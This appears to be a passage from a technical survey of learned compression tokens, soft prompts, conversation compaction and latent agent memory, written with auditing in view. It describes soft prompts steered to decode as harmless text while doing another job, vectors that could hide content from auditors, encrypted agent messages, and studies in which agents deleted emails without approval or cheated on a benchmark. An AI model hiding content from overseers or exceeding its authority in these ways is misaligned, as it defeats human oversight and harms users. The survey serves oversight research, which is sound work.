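A Cartridge can also change answers that have nothing to do with its document. Laguna and colleagues measure this as

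R⁻ = E[ D( P(· | q), P(· | Z, q) ) ]

where q is an unrelated question and D is any measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Self-study never trains on such questions, so nothing keeps R⁻ small. In their experiments, Cartridges disturbed unrelated answers more than the full document did. Some responses attributed invented quotations to the document or claimed that it supplied the answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen little sign of this. As their caches grew, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. But that was a small check, and a multiple-choice score can't register an invented quotation.

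Laguna and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds general questions to the training data and trains the Cartridge to reproduce the answers the model gives without any document. The second uses a router, which compares each incoming question with examples and removes the Cartridge when the question seems unrelated. Both reduced the side effects and kept the gains on the document. The router makes the system's behaviour easier to predict, because a Cartridge that isn't loaded can't affect the answer.

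In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) found that a Cartridge's keys barely change during training, whereas its values change a lot. Diaz then combined the values of a Cartridge trained on medical records with the keys of one trained on unrelated material. With this combination, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers to 200 five-option questions about the records fell from 76 to 68, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 71 to 57. Diaz concludes that keys work as interchangeable routers and that values hold most of the compressed content.

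The swap changed which questions were answered correctly more than the totals suggest. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68 questions correctly after the swap, but it had answered only 34 of those correctly before. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, they would share about 26 questions. Guessing alone gets 40 of 200 right, so luck explains part of the turnover, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that the keys can be ignored.

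### 1,568 tokens in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues wanted to know how much text a single input vector can hold. They used the soft-prompt method, but made the task the reproduction of one particular text. For a text t₁, …, t_N, they adjusted a vector m to minimise

−Σ log P( tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

Each text took up to 5,000 steps, or 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU for the larger models and longer texts. The table gives the longest texts that met the standard for accurate reconstruction.

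| Model | Tokens from books | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Results on fan fiction published after October 2024 were about the same as on the books, so the models weren't just reproducing text from their training data.

The standard required the model to predict more than 99% of tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens each time. A text of 1,568 tokens could therefore contain up to 15 errors, and when the model generates freely, an early error could cause later ones.

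This much text can fit in the vector, which has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. At just under 17 bits each, 1,568 tokens take up about 26,600 bits, or 41% of the space.

The model uses much less of the space than that, because it can predict much of ordinary text by itself. Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words, or about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits. The usable capacity seems to be a nearly fixed number of bits for each model. A text fits if the model's total uncertainty about it is below that number, so fewer random words fit than words from a book.

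Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. Compression saves positions in the model's context but not disk space, since a vector of 8,192 bytes is slightly larger than the text it encodes.

This result is about two orders of magnitude above the tenfold limit of ordinary encoders. A compressor that encodes a text in one pass evidently uses little of a vector's capacity. An auditor can use the figure of 1,568 tokens to judge how much someone could hide in a vector with a few minutes of computing, but it is a poor guide to what a typical compression token contains.

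### Tokens that come with a decoder

Training vectors to reproduce a text also provides a way to read them. With Kuratov and colleagues' method, anyone who has the model can load the vector and generate the text. The in-context autoencoder is built with a decoder, although later fine-tuning could make the decoder less exact. A Cartridge trained on next-word prediction reproduces its document.

Vectors trained only to be useful have no such decoder. Gist tokens can achieve a low loss by keeping only what the response needs. A self-study Cartridge falls in between, because an auditor can load it and ask questions, and training rewarded good answers. But if the model can't answer a question about a patient's allergies, the record may not have mentioned any, or the training conversations may not have covered them. Any answer it does give could also be invented.

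Comparing vectors works poorly for checking whether a learned compression token encodes a suspected text, though it works well for embeddings and ordinary caches. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starts. Every vector reproduced the text perfectly, yet the cosine similarities between them were almost never above 0.8 and overlapped with those between vectors for different texts.

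The auditor could instead measure the probability the model assigns to the suspected text with and without the vector. If someone trained the vector on that text, loading the vector should make the text far more probable. This should also work when the auditor has only part of the text, though less reliably, since the vector was trained to reproduce the text from its start.

A working decoder shows that the text can be recovered, but it leaves the other questions open. Reproducing a 100-token note probably takes only a few hundred of a vector's roughly 4,900 usable bits, so a perfect reproduction doesn't show that the vector has no other effect on the model. Removing one sentence from the stored text is also difficult. In the cases Kuratov and colleagues examined, blending two vectors for the same text produced errors at some point between them, so editing the vector's numbers is unlikely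 to remove a sentence cleanly. The operator would have to edit the text and train a new vector.

### Why the nearest words mislead

Soft prompts sit in the same space as word vectors, so it is tempting to read each one as the closest word:

word at position i = argmax over w of e(w) · pᵢ

where e(w) is the vector of word w. The output is usually gibberish. According to Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, feeding these words back to the model also loses all the improvement that the soft prompt had brought.

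Khashabi and colleagues showed that the nearest words can be worse than gibberish. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, and added a term to the loss that pulled the vectors towards a text of their choice:

loss(p) + γ · |p − e(target text)|² / L

With γ = 0.01, they tried 62 target texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web and elsewhere. The table gives averages over all the texts. Word overlap is 100 when the decoded prompt and the target text contain the same words.

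| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt (%) | Accuracy, steered soft prompt (%) | Word overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| Topic of a news article | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Kind of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

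One soft prompt for grading film reviews decoded, word for word, as a line of code that keeps a number between two limits. It scored 50.5%, about the same as an ordinary soft prompt. Steering soft prompts towards a true description of the task worked no better than steering them towards irrelevant text, and both reduced accuracy by about 1.5%.

Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that disadvantages a minority group but decodes as a harmless instruction. A customer who checked the decoded text would wrongly believe the prompt was harmless.

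The experiment shows that a sensible decoding is no evidence of what a soft prompt does. It doesn't show that soft prompts commonly decode as plausible but false sentences, because it searched specifically for misleading prompts and started each search from the target text's own word vectors. The models are old and small by current standards, but the effect grew with model size. On one task, the misleading prompts had a relative accuracy loss of 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and only 0.2% with the largest.

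Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words fails for several reasons. Many different vectors have the same nearest word, and later layers can amplify small differences between these vectors into large differences in behaviour. Many different vectors can also have the same effect, so training from another random start gives a different prompt with different nearest words. Finally, the ordinary loss doesn't reward closeness to the vector of any word, let alone a relevant one.

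Trained vectors also tend to end up in places the model never encountered during training. Word vectors are scattered thinly through a space of thousands of dimensions, so the nearest word may be far away. Patel and colleagues suspect that the model's behaviour between word vectors is jagged and hard to interpret. However, Khashabi and colleagues' steered prompts stayed close enough to real words to decode as them and still did a different job, so distance isn't the whole explanation.

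Rewarding readability during training hasn't solved the problem. Patel and colleagues used a method that searches for prompts made of real words, and added a reward for word sequences to which a language model assigns high probability. On film reviews with five-word prompts, accuracy fell from 81% to 71%. The prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is no clearer. With 15 words, the search produced "Site" three times, then "Manager" and "State" repeatedly. These experiments used small GPT-2 models, and a better measure of readability might improve the results.

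### Asking the model for a description

A model that can use a soft prompt may also be able to describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* with InSPEcT, a version of the early verbaliser Patchscopes. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and copies the hidden vectors from one layer. It then gives the model a list of task descriptions ending in blank placeholders, and inserts the copied vectors at those placeholders. If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

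The best descriptions named every class label, as in "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became longer and more accurate. Ramati and colleagues excluded one of their five tasks from the results because accuracy and readability were both low.

Ramati and colleagues also used the method to look for shortcuts that models learn from training data. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, certain words happen to occur with certain answers, and models learn to rely on them. These words appeared in descriptions of soft prompts trained on the dataset, and when they did, the model's predictions tended to be biased toward the matching answers. This is a correlation, and they point out that they didn't test whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour.

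InSPEcT depends heavily on which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go into. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most pairs of layers give nonsense, and that finding a good pair for Llama-3.1-8B required trying 1,024 pairs. The search scores each description against the right answer, which an auditor doesn't have. When Kongsomjit and colleagues chose the pair using one set of five-label tasks and then used it on new ones, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

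They instead trained a translator, a copy of the same model fine-tuned on thousands of soft prompts paired with the labels of their tasks. It recovered 80% of the labels on new tasks. Given a soft prompt for sorting sentences about analgesics, antifungals, antibiotics, antivirals and antipyretics, the translator named the first four but missed antipyretics and wrongly added antiseptics.

A second translator learned from a more varied set of 539 tasks and wrote full instructions. Kongsomjit and colleagues gave these instructions to the model in place of the soft prompts and scored the outputs by their overlap with the right answers. The instructions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT.

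Instructions written by people also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, where the soft prompts averaged about 0.7 on held-out examples, so the 32% doesn't necessarily mean the translation was poor. Most of what these soft prompts contribute may be missing from any ordinary description of the task. Some of it could simply be the exact format of the answer. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, so it wouldn't reveal a shortcut or a hidden bias.

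The translator's mistakes are hard to spot. For a soft prompt that grades film reviews, it wrote a fluent, specific instruction to sort messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information. To get the 32%, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten descriptions per soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. An auditor who has only the soft prompt can't make that selection. The translator also probably works for only one base model.

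Asking a model directly what a soft prompt means can fail. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a model that finds objects in images. When asked what the new tokens meant, the model usually named the token they had started from, a blank space. As a workaround, the model described images with the soft prompt active, and the descriptions were then summarised as a written prompt. This scored only 0.3 points above the 12.2 achieved by the same procedure without the soft prompt.

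The most encouraging results come from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. For each trait, such as flattery or brevity, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's vector, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then asked the model a dozen questions about the word, had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction, and replaced the word with that instruction. Across seven traits, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The instructions closed 83% on average, while a single synonym closed only 25%.

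Some of the synonyms worked even though a person would not guess why. For a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model. A reader who saw "lack" in a report on a stored vector would probably dismiss it as noise.

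Substituting the description for the vector is the best check these methods offer, but a description can pass without being accurate. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the description told the model to reply with random characters, give single random words or refuse to engage. It scored 127% because it made the model's answers worse than the training examples. For a word trained to make the model say "like" more often, the vector closed the whole gap and the description closed 32% of it. The researchers had chosen both of these simple traits in advance, so they knew what to measure. An auditor with an unfamiliar vector would first have to guess which behaviour to test.

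## Compacted conversation histories in deployed services

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can take in at once. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the agent calls the model, it sends the whole history, including every tool call and result, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Once the history passes a threshold, the agent replaces it with something shorter and continues working. Developers call this compaction.

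Agents often compact well before the window is full, because models use long histories less well. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this problem context rot. Shorter histories are also cheaper. In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) had Anthropic's model Claude process five customer-service tickets. By the 15th turn, the agent had sent the model 88,047 tokens without compaction and 53,772 with one compaction along the way.

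### One call to OpenAI's service

OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the reference page for its standalone compaction service, includes a small example.

1. The developer sends the full history, which consists of a user's request for a web page for a dog-petting café and the model's reply.
2. The service returns the user's request word for word. In place of the reply, it returns a compaction item containing a string of encrypted characters.
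3. The developer puts both in front of the user's next message and sends them to the model.

The example lists 139 tokens of input and 438 of output, so compaction saves nothing on a history this short.

According to the same page, the service returns all the user's messages followed by one compaction item. The item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning, according to earlier documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In the current guide, OpenAI states only that the new window can include items retained from the old one.

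OpenAI also offers automatic compaction, which runs inside an ordinary request and protects the user's words less well. OpenAI tells developers that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item, because the item carries the necessary context. A developer who does this also drops the user's earlier messages, leaving the model with only what the item preserved of them.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the item

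OpenAI describes the item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning" and as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The guide identifies a few of the item's contents, such as the definitions of any tools that the developer added during the conversation, which automatic compaction saves.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't state whether the rest is text, vectors or a mixture. Bolin writes that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, and the guide in places calls it a summary that the model produces, but neither phrase specifies a format. gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) relays an outsider's report that a language model writes a summary before the encryption, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't confirm this.

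Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the model wrote an ordinary summary that users could read, and this became the new input. OpenAI replaced the summary with the encrypted item, and Bolin gives efficiency as the reason. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Context Compaction* that Codex still writes a plain-text summary when it runs another company's model.

Customers can pass the item on or leave it out, but they can't edit its contents. OpenAI has also deprecated the option to give custom instructions for compaction. Customers can still keep their own copy of the original history.

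Customers store encrypted reasoning and send it back, as they do with compaction items. Bolin explains that OpenAI decrypts this reasoning on its own servers. If a customer has opted for zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. If compaction items work the same way, an investigator might need the customer to supply an item and OpenAI to decrypt it.

### Readable summaries and memory files

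Anthropic's service returns a text summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes it on the server to replace the older turns, and developers can keep recent turns word for word. In Navid's test, the first summary condensed 15 messages and covered the task, the two finished tickets, notes on the tools and the next step. The compaction request had 5,661 input tokens, and the next ordinary request had 2,087.

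Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier guide, gives the default prompt for these summaries. The prompt calls for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention the user's rules. Customers can replace the prompt.

Anthropic's longer-term memory is also text. With the *Memory tool*, Claude issues commands to create, read, update and delete files, and the customer's application carries them out.

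| Product | What the system keeps | Can the customer read it? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compaction, standalone | User messages and an encrypted item | Only the user messages | The customer can omit the item but not edit its contents |
| Anthropic compaction | A written summary | Yes | The customer can replace the prompt or write the summary instead |
| Anthropic memory tool | Files in the customer's own storage | Yes | Claude and the developer |
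| Memory in the Claude app | A list of short files | Yes | Claude and the user |

The last row is based on Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, also summarises its history with a language model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, finds that only Gemini CLI then has the model check the summary for missing critical information.

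UK AISI's evaluation software lets outside testers have the model's provider compact the conversation history. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the provider returns the history in a provider-specific representation. A tester who uses this option with an OpenAI model therefore can't read part of the history the model is working from.

### Three kinds of opacity

A stored history can be unreadable because someone has encrypted readable text, because the text itself has become hard to follow, or because the history consists of vectors with no underlying text, and the remedy depends on the cause.

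| Kind of opacity | Vendor | Customer | Outside auditor | What would open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted readable text | Can decrypt and read it | Can't read it | Can read it only if the vendor decrypts it | The key |
| Text that is hard to follow | Can see the words but may misunderstand them | The same, with access to the text | The same, with access to the text | The original history, a plainer rewrite, or test runs |
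| Vectors with no words behind them | Can load them into the model and examine them | Can do little without the model | Needs the vectors, the model and suitable tools | A decoder or verbaliser, often only in part |

Encrypted text is already common. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how two providers send customers' applications an encrypted copy of the model's raw reasoning, which the applications store and return. Since early June 2026, Codex has also encrypted the instructions a main agent gives its subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Developers could previously read these instructions in the session history.

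Summaries can become hard for people to follow if nobody asks for them to stay clear. One of Anthropic's sample prompts tells the model to optimise a summary for the assistant's ability to continue, "not human readability". Training could make summaries even harder to read. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model to summarise its own history as part of reinforcement learning. If this training rewards only success on the task, a shorthand that only the model understands would do as well as plain English.

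Learned compression tokens are an example of vectors with no words behind them, so decrypting them would give an auditor only numbers.

Encryption can also be combined with either of the other two. If OpenAI decrypted compaction items for an auditor, the auditor might find a clear summary, a confusing one or a set of vectors. It isn't possible to tell which from OpenAI's documentation.

### What summaries lose

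A short summary can't hold a long list of exact facts. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 drug-test results from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then tested it on 20 of them. Claude got 40% right and replied that it didn't have the information for the rest. That score seems too high to hold for the whole list, since 800 results in 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four characters each. In a later comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25% after twofold compression and zero after fivefold, while Claude Opus scored 80% and 45%.

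Repeated summarisation can lose rules, even though there are fewer of them to preserve. Zahn and Chana also placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. They then summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again. The model retained 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. Where it had lost a decision, it used the usual default without indicating uncertainty.

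Salle and colleagues measured the same kind of loss on long programming tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules forbid it to copy the original, go online or submit anything but its own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may reflect the mix of models, since models that compact more often contribute more of the late summaries. Across all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

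Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that 19% were missing from the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work, and 37% of the constraints on what the agent should leave alone. They suspect that models write down the information they need to continue, which may not include everything they need to continue correctly.

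A vendor that judges its compaction by benchmark scores could easily miss the loss of rules. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to task performance. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

None of these figures measures OpenAI's encrypted item. Salle and colleagues ran every model in OpenCode, an open-source agent that replaces the whole history with a written summary. ProgramBench's rules are in the first user message, which OpenAI's standalone service would return word for word. Keeping the user's messages beside an opaque item may therefore protect the user's rules better than replacing everything with a readable summary. Keeping those messages wouldn't protect a rule the agent found in a project file or a promise it made in a reply.

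Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report much heavier losses, with only 17% of user constraints surviving on average. They tested mostly openly available models and built many of their 100,000-token histories by joining unrelated conversations, so constraints may well survive more often in real sessions. They raised survival to over 90% by having a separate program collect the user's constraints and attach them to each summary.

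### Why a readable summary may not predict behaviour

A reader who has only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. Comparing it with the original history shows what was left out, but may still not reveal what the agent will do.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without the user's approval. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary omitted this instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. Predicting a deletion whenever the instruction was missing would therefore have been wrong in 47 sessions. The agent also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

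Repeating the rule in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the rule and the task may sometimes have conflicted.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents crossed the limits on their authority in 87% of runs when compaction omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them. This is good evidence that omitting the limits, rather than shortening the history, causes the violations, but the inbox results suggest that keeping a rule isn't always enough. Keeping the full history isn't always enough either, since *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study in which models obeyed prohibitions less as conversations went on.

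Even a complete summary can leave a decision open. In Navid's test, the second summary listed the planned priority for a customer's ticket as "medium, or high since she is locked out".

The effect of a summary also depends on which model reads it. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Salle and colleagues point out that Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain the difference.

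Replaying the agent from the same summary, with and without a lost rule, can show whether the rule would change what the agent does next, but not why it misbehaved earlier. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they started cheating before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context.

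## Latent memory modules within and between agents

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its compaction items contain text or vectors. Researchers have published designs and test results for several memory systems that do give the model vectors. Readers can therefore see what these systems write and read, and how much their developers learned by inspecting them.

Under Hu and colleagues' classification of latent memory, Memorilla generates new vectors, ElasticMem and Cache-to-Cache transform stored states, and LatentMAS mostly reuses them.

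### Memory tokens inside one model

MemoryLLM keeps a pool of dedicated memory tokens, which are vectors with no corresponding words, inside the model's latent space and updates the pool itself. Its successor, M+, adds long-term storage across the model's layers and searches it using the model's current hidden state. Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEMORILLA* that these memories, like saved KV caches, work only with the model that wrote them.

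MemGen produces memory while the model is writing. It uses two small adapters, one to determine where to insert memory vectors and the other to generate them. Once frozen, the adapters count as part of the weights, so only the inserted vectors are external memory. An auditor would have to record these vectors as they appeared.

The available comparisons of MemGen and M+ come from teams with rival systems. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) retrained both on the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B. Across four question-answering tests, MemGen averaged 67% and M+ 60%, while the best of seven text-based memories scored 43%. On ALFWorld, where an agent does chores in a simulated household, the best text-based memory succeeded in 42% of episodes, compared with 36% for MemGen and 30% for M+.

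*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared MemGen with giving the model the full text. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 54.6% and 54.7%, but MemGen's answers shared more wording with the reference answers, scoring 58 on ROUGE-L against 53. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MemGen was less accurate, at 44% against 52%.

### ElasticMem, which gives each note a budget

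ElasticMem handles every stored passage separately.

1. Before any question arrives, run each passage through a frozen copy of the language model. Save the text, the last hidden vector as a search key, and the hidden vectors of the last 20 tokens as content.
2. When a question arrives, have the model generate one extra token. The token's meaning is irrelevant, but the hidden vector it produces becomes the search query.
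3. Find the 9 to 21 passages, depending on the task, whose keys are closest to the query.
4. Use a small network to compare these passages and assign each one a budget of 0 to 20 vectors.
5. Take that many of the passage's saved vectors, counting back from its end. Convert them with another small network into vectors that suit the model's input, and insert them after the question.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the two networks and an adapter on the model based on whether the final output was right. The saved vectors never change.

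With Qwen2.5-7B, ElasticMem averaged 83% on the four question-answering tests and succeeded in 53% of ALFWorld episodes. It used 443 tokens per question, compared with 291 for MemGen and between about 1,200 and 17,000 for the text-based memories.

Feng and colleagues state that the main comparison isn't matched in compute, and they trained the latent systems on each task. To see how much training mattered, they also trained a text-memory version with reinforcement learning. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, this version scored 65%, or 68% with a larger adapter. ElasticMem scored 84%, and the best untrained text system scored 42%. Training can therefore account for about three-fifths of ElasticMem's apparent advantage over text. The rest could come from the vectors, the method of choosing passages, or both. Feng and colleagues timed only the latent systems, and ElasticMem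 was the fastest.

The budgets partly show what the memory is doing. One question was about how meditation had helped someone study. The highest-ranked passages were about group projects and studying with friends, but they received small budgets. Lower-ranked passages linking meditation to stress, and anxiety to concentration, received larger ones. In an ALFWorld task to heat an apple and put it on a countertop, a note about cooling an object and putting it on a shelf received a large budget, probably because both tasks end with putting an object on an open surface. Feng and colleagues caution that such cases don't establish that any one memory caused the success.

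An operator could log the budgets and read the text of every passage that received a nonzero one. This would show which passages reached the model, but not what information the model used from them. A budget of zero does not quite prove that a passage had no effect, because the network compares all the retrieved passages before it sets any budget. Removing a passage is simpler, since each has its own entry and deleting it leaves the others unchanged.

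### Memorilla's frozen encoder and trained reader

Memorilla combines information from a whole collection into a few new vectors for each question. It has three parts, and training changes only the middle one.

The first part is a frozen encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. It turns each document into one embedding of 2,560 numbers, which takes up about 5 KB. The second is a reader with about 194 million parameters. It starts with 16 learned vectors, called slots, and adjusts them to the embedding of the question. Each slot then attends to every document embedding in the store, and the reader converts the results into vectors of the right size for the language model:

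(m₁, …, m₁₆) = reader( embeddings of all documents, embedding of the question )

The third part is a frozen language model, usually Qwen3-8B, which receives the 16 vectors followed by the question in words. The documents never enter its context.

Fallahpour and colleagues trained the reader in three stages. It first learned, from two million examples, to give the language model enough information to paraphrase Wikipedia passages. It was then trained on 1.3 million examples of question answering and summarising, and finally on the training portions of the eight benchmarks.

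Memorilla had the best average score across those benchmarks. On FactKG, which tests whether a claim agrees with a set of facts, it scored 84.3%, compared with 80.4% for the same language model reading all the facts. It also used 108 times fewer document tokens. On short medical abstracts, Memorilla scored 59%, compared with 67% for reading the full text. It was better than text retrieval at answering "why" and "how" questions about stories but worse at "who" and "which" questions, so it seems to preserve the gist of a story better than the names in it.

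The speed advantage depends on the size of the collection. With 512 documents, Memorilla answered in 0.74 seconds and the full-text model took 19.9 seconds. With one document, both took about 0.75 seconds.

These comparisons also aren't matched in training, because the reader was trained on each benchmark and the language model reading the full text was not. When Fallahpour and colleagues replaced every document embedding with random noise, FactKG accuracy on a smaller language model fell by 5.9 points, from 82.6% to about 77%. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the store's contents. The 16 vectors seem to work partly as a soft prompt that adapts the model to the task and partly as a memory of the documents.

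A variant of the reader that couldn't see the question scored 78.7% on FactKG, and replacing its documents with noise changed the score by 0.04 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that this memory worked well, although the system made no measurable use of the memory's contents.

### The TextWorld result

Fallahpour and colleagues also tested Memorilla on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games with up to 65 rooms. The agent has 50 turns to explore, pick up objects and reach a goal. After most turns, the system embeds what just happened as a new document, and the reader condenses all the documents so far into eight vectors. The agent, a frozen Qwen3-4B, still receives the full history as text. Training changed only the reader, which started from random values, and used the game score as the reward.

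| Agent | Games completed in at least one of three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full text history | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| Full text history and an untrained reader | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| Full text history and a trained reader | 37.5% | 24.2% |

The difference in the first column is 15 games against 10, out of 40 held-out games. Ten of the games appeared twice, so only 30 were distinct. The agent with trained memory was less likely to circle through rooms it had already explored, and it used up its token allowance in 58% of attempts, down from 71%.

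The result is weaker evidence for latent memory than it first appears, because the reader was trained on 800 game prompts, while no part of the text-only agent was. Some of the gain might come from eight vectors that act as a general instruction to stop going round in circles, whatever happened in the current game. Giving the trained reader the history of a different game would help separate this effect from memory of the current one.

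The complete history was available as text in all three conditions, but an overseer who read all of it would still have missed something that changed the agent's behaviour. Fallahpour and colleagues studied the memory through ablations and example games and don't report decoding the vectors into words.

A latent store can give the model text instead of vectors. LatentGraphMem, a system by Zhang and colleagues, extracts short facts from a document, searches them by embedding, and passes the selected facts to the language model as text. With Qwen3-8B, its accuracy averaged 63%, compared with 55% for MemGen, although its answers shared less wording with the reference answers. A person can read exactly what the model receives, though it may still be hard to explain why the search chose those facts.

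### LatentMAS

When several agents work on one problem, each often reads what the last one wrote. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system that needs no training and in which agents write text only at the final step. Its sequential form uses the same model, with different instructions, as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions as ordinary text.
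2. Instead of choosing a word, the system takes the top-layer hidden vector h, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and feeds the result back in as the next input.
3. It repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting vectors latent thoughts.
4. The critic receives the planner's entire KV cache, which covers both the text and the latent thoughts, and places it in front of its own.
5. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in words.

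The fixed matrix is needed because top-layer vectors are quite different from the word vectors a model normally takes as input. The matrix is approximately W_out⁺ W_in, where W_in is the table of word vectors, W_out is the matrix that turns hidden vectors into scores for each word, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. On three tests, using the fixed matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3%.

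The table compares a single model, a text team and a latent team, all using Qwen3-14B. The text team had the same four roles.

| Test | Accuracy (%): single, text, latent | Output tokens: single, text, latent | Seconds per run: single, text, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard school science | 92.6, 95.9, 95.6 | 773, 2,985, 426 | 338, 5,125, 1,136 |
| School maths | 83.7, 93.8, 95.2 | 1,118, 3,324, 644 | 536, 3,729, 1,952 |
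| Medical exam questions | 64.7, 80.3, 80.7 | 1,746, 3,444, 1,841 | 1,360, 4,142, 1,420 |
| Basic programming | 68.5, 72.8, 75.7 | 1,858, 4,971, 1,621 | 2,410, 8,728, 2,400 |
| Harder programming | 76.8, 81.1, 86.5 | 2,366, 5,934, 2,042 | 1,084, 4,062, 1,285 |

Zou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 14.6% over a single model, but their average gain over teams that communicate in text is 2.8% for the sequential team and 4.6% for a hierarchical one, in which specialists work separately and a summariser combines their work. Averaging the individual Qwen3 results gives smaller gains of about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of the individual gains are tiny in absolute terms, such as a 3.4-point gain on a 30-problem maths contest, which is one extra problem solved.

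The latent teams produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than the text teams and ran about four times as fast.

The text and latent teams used the same models and roles, but text agents could write thousands of tokens each, while latent agents took at most 80 steps. LatentMAS matched or slightly beat the text teams with less compute. A text team told to keep its messages short might have achieved some of the same savings, but Zou and colleagues don't report testing one.

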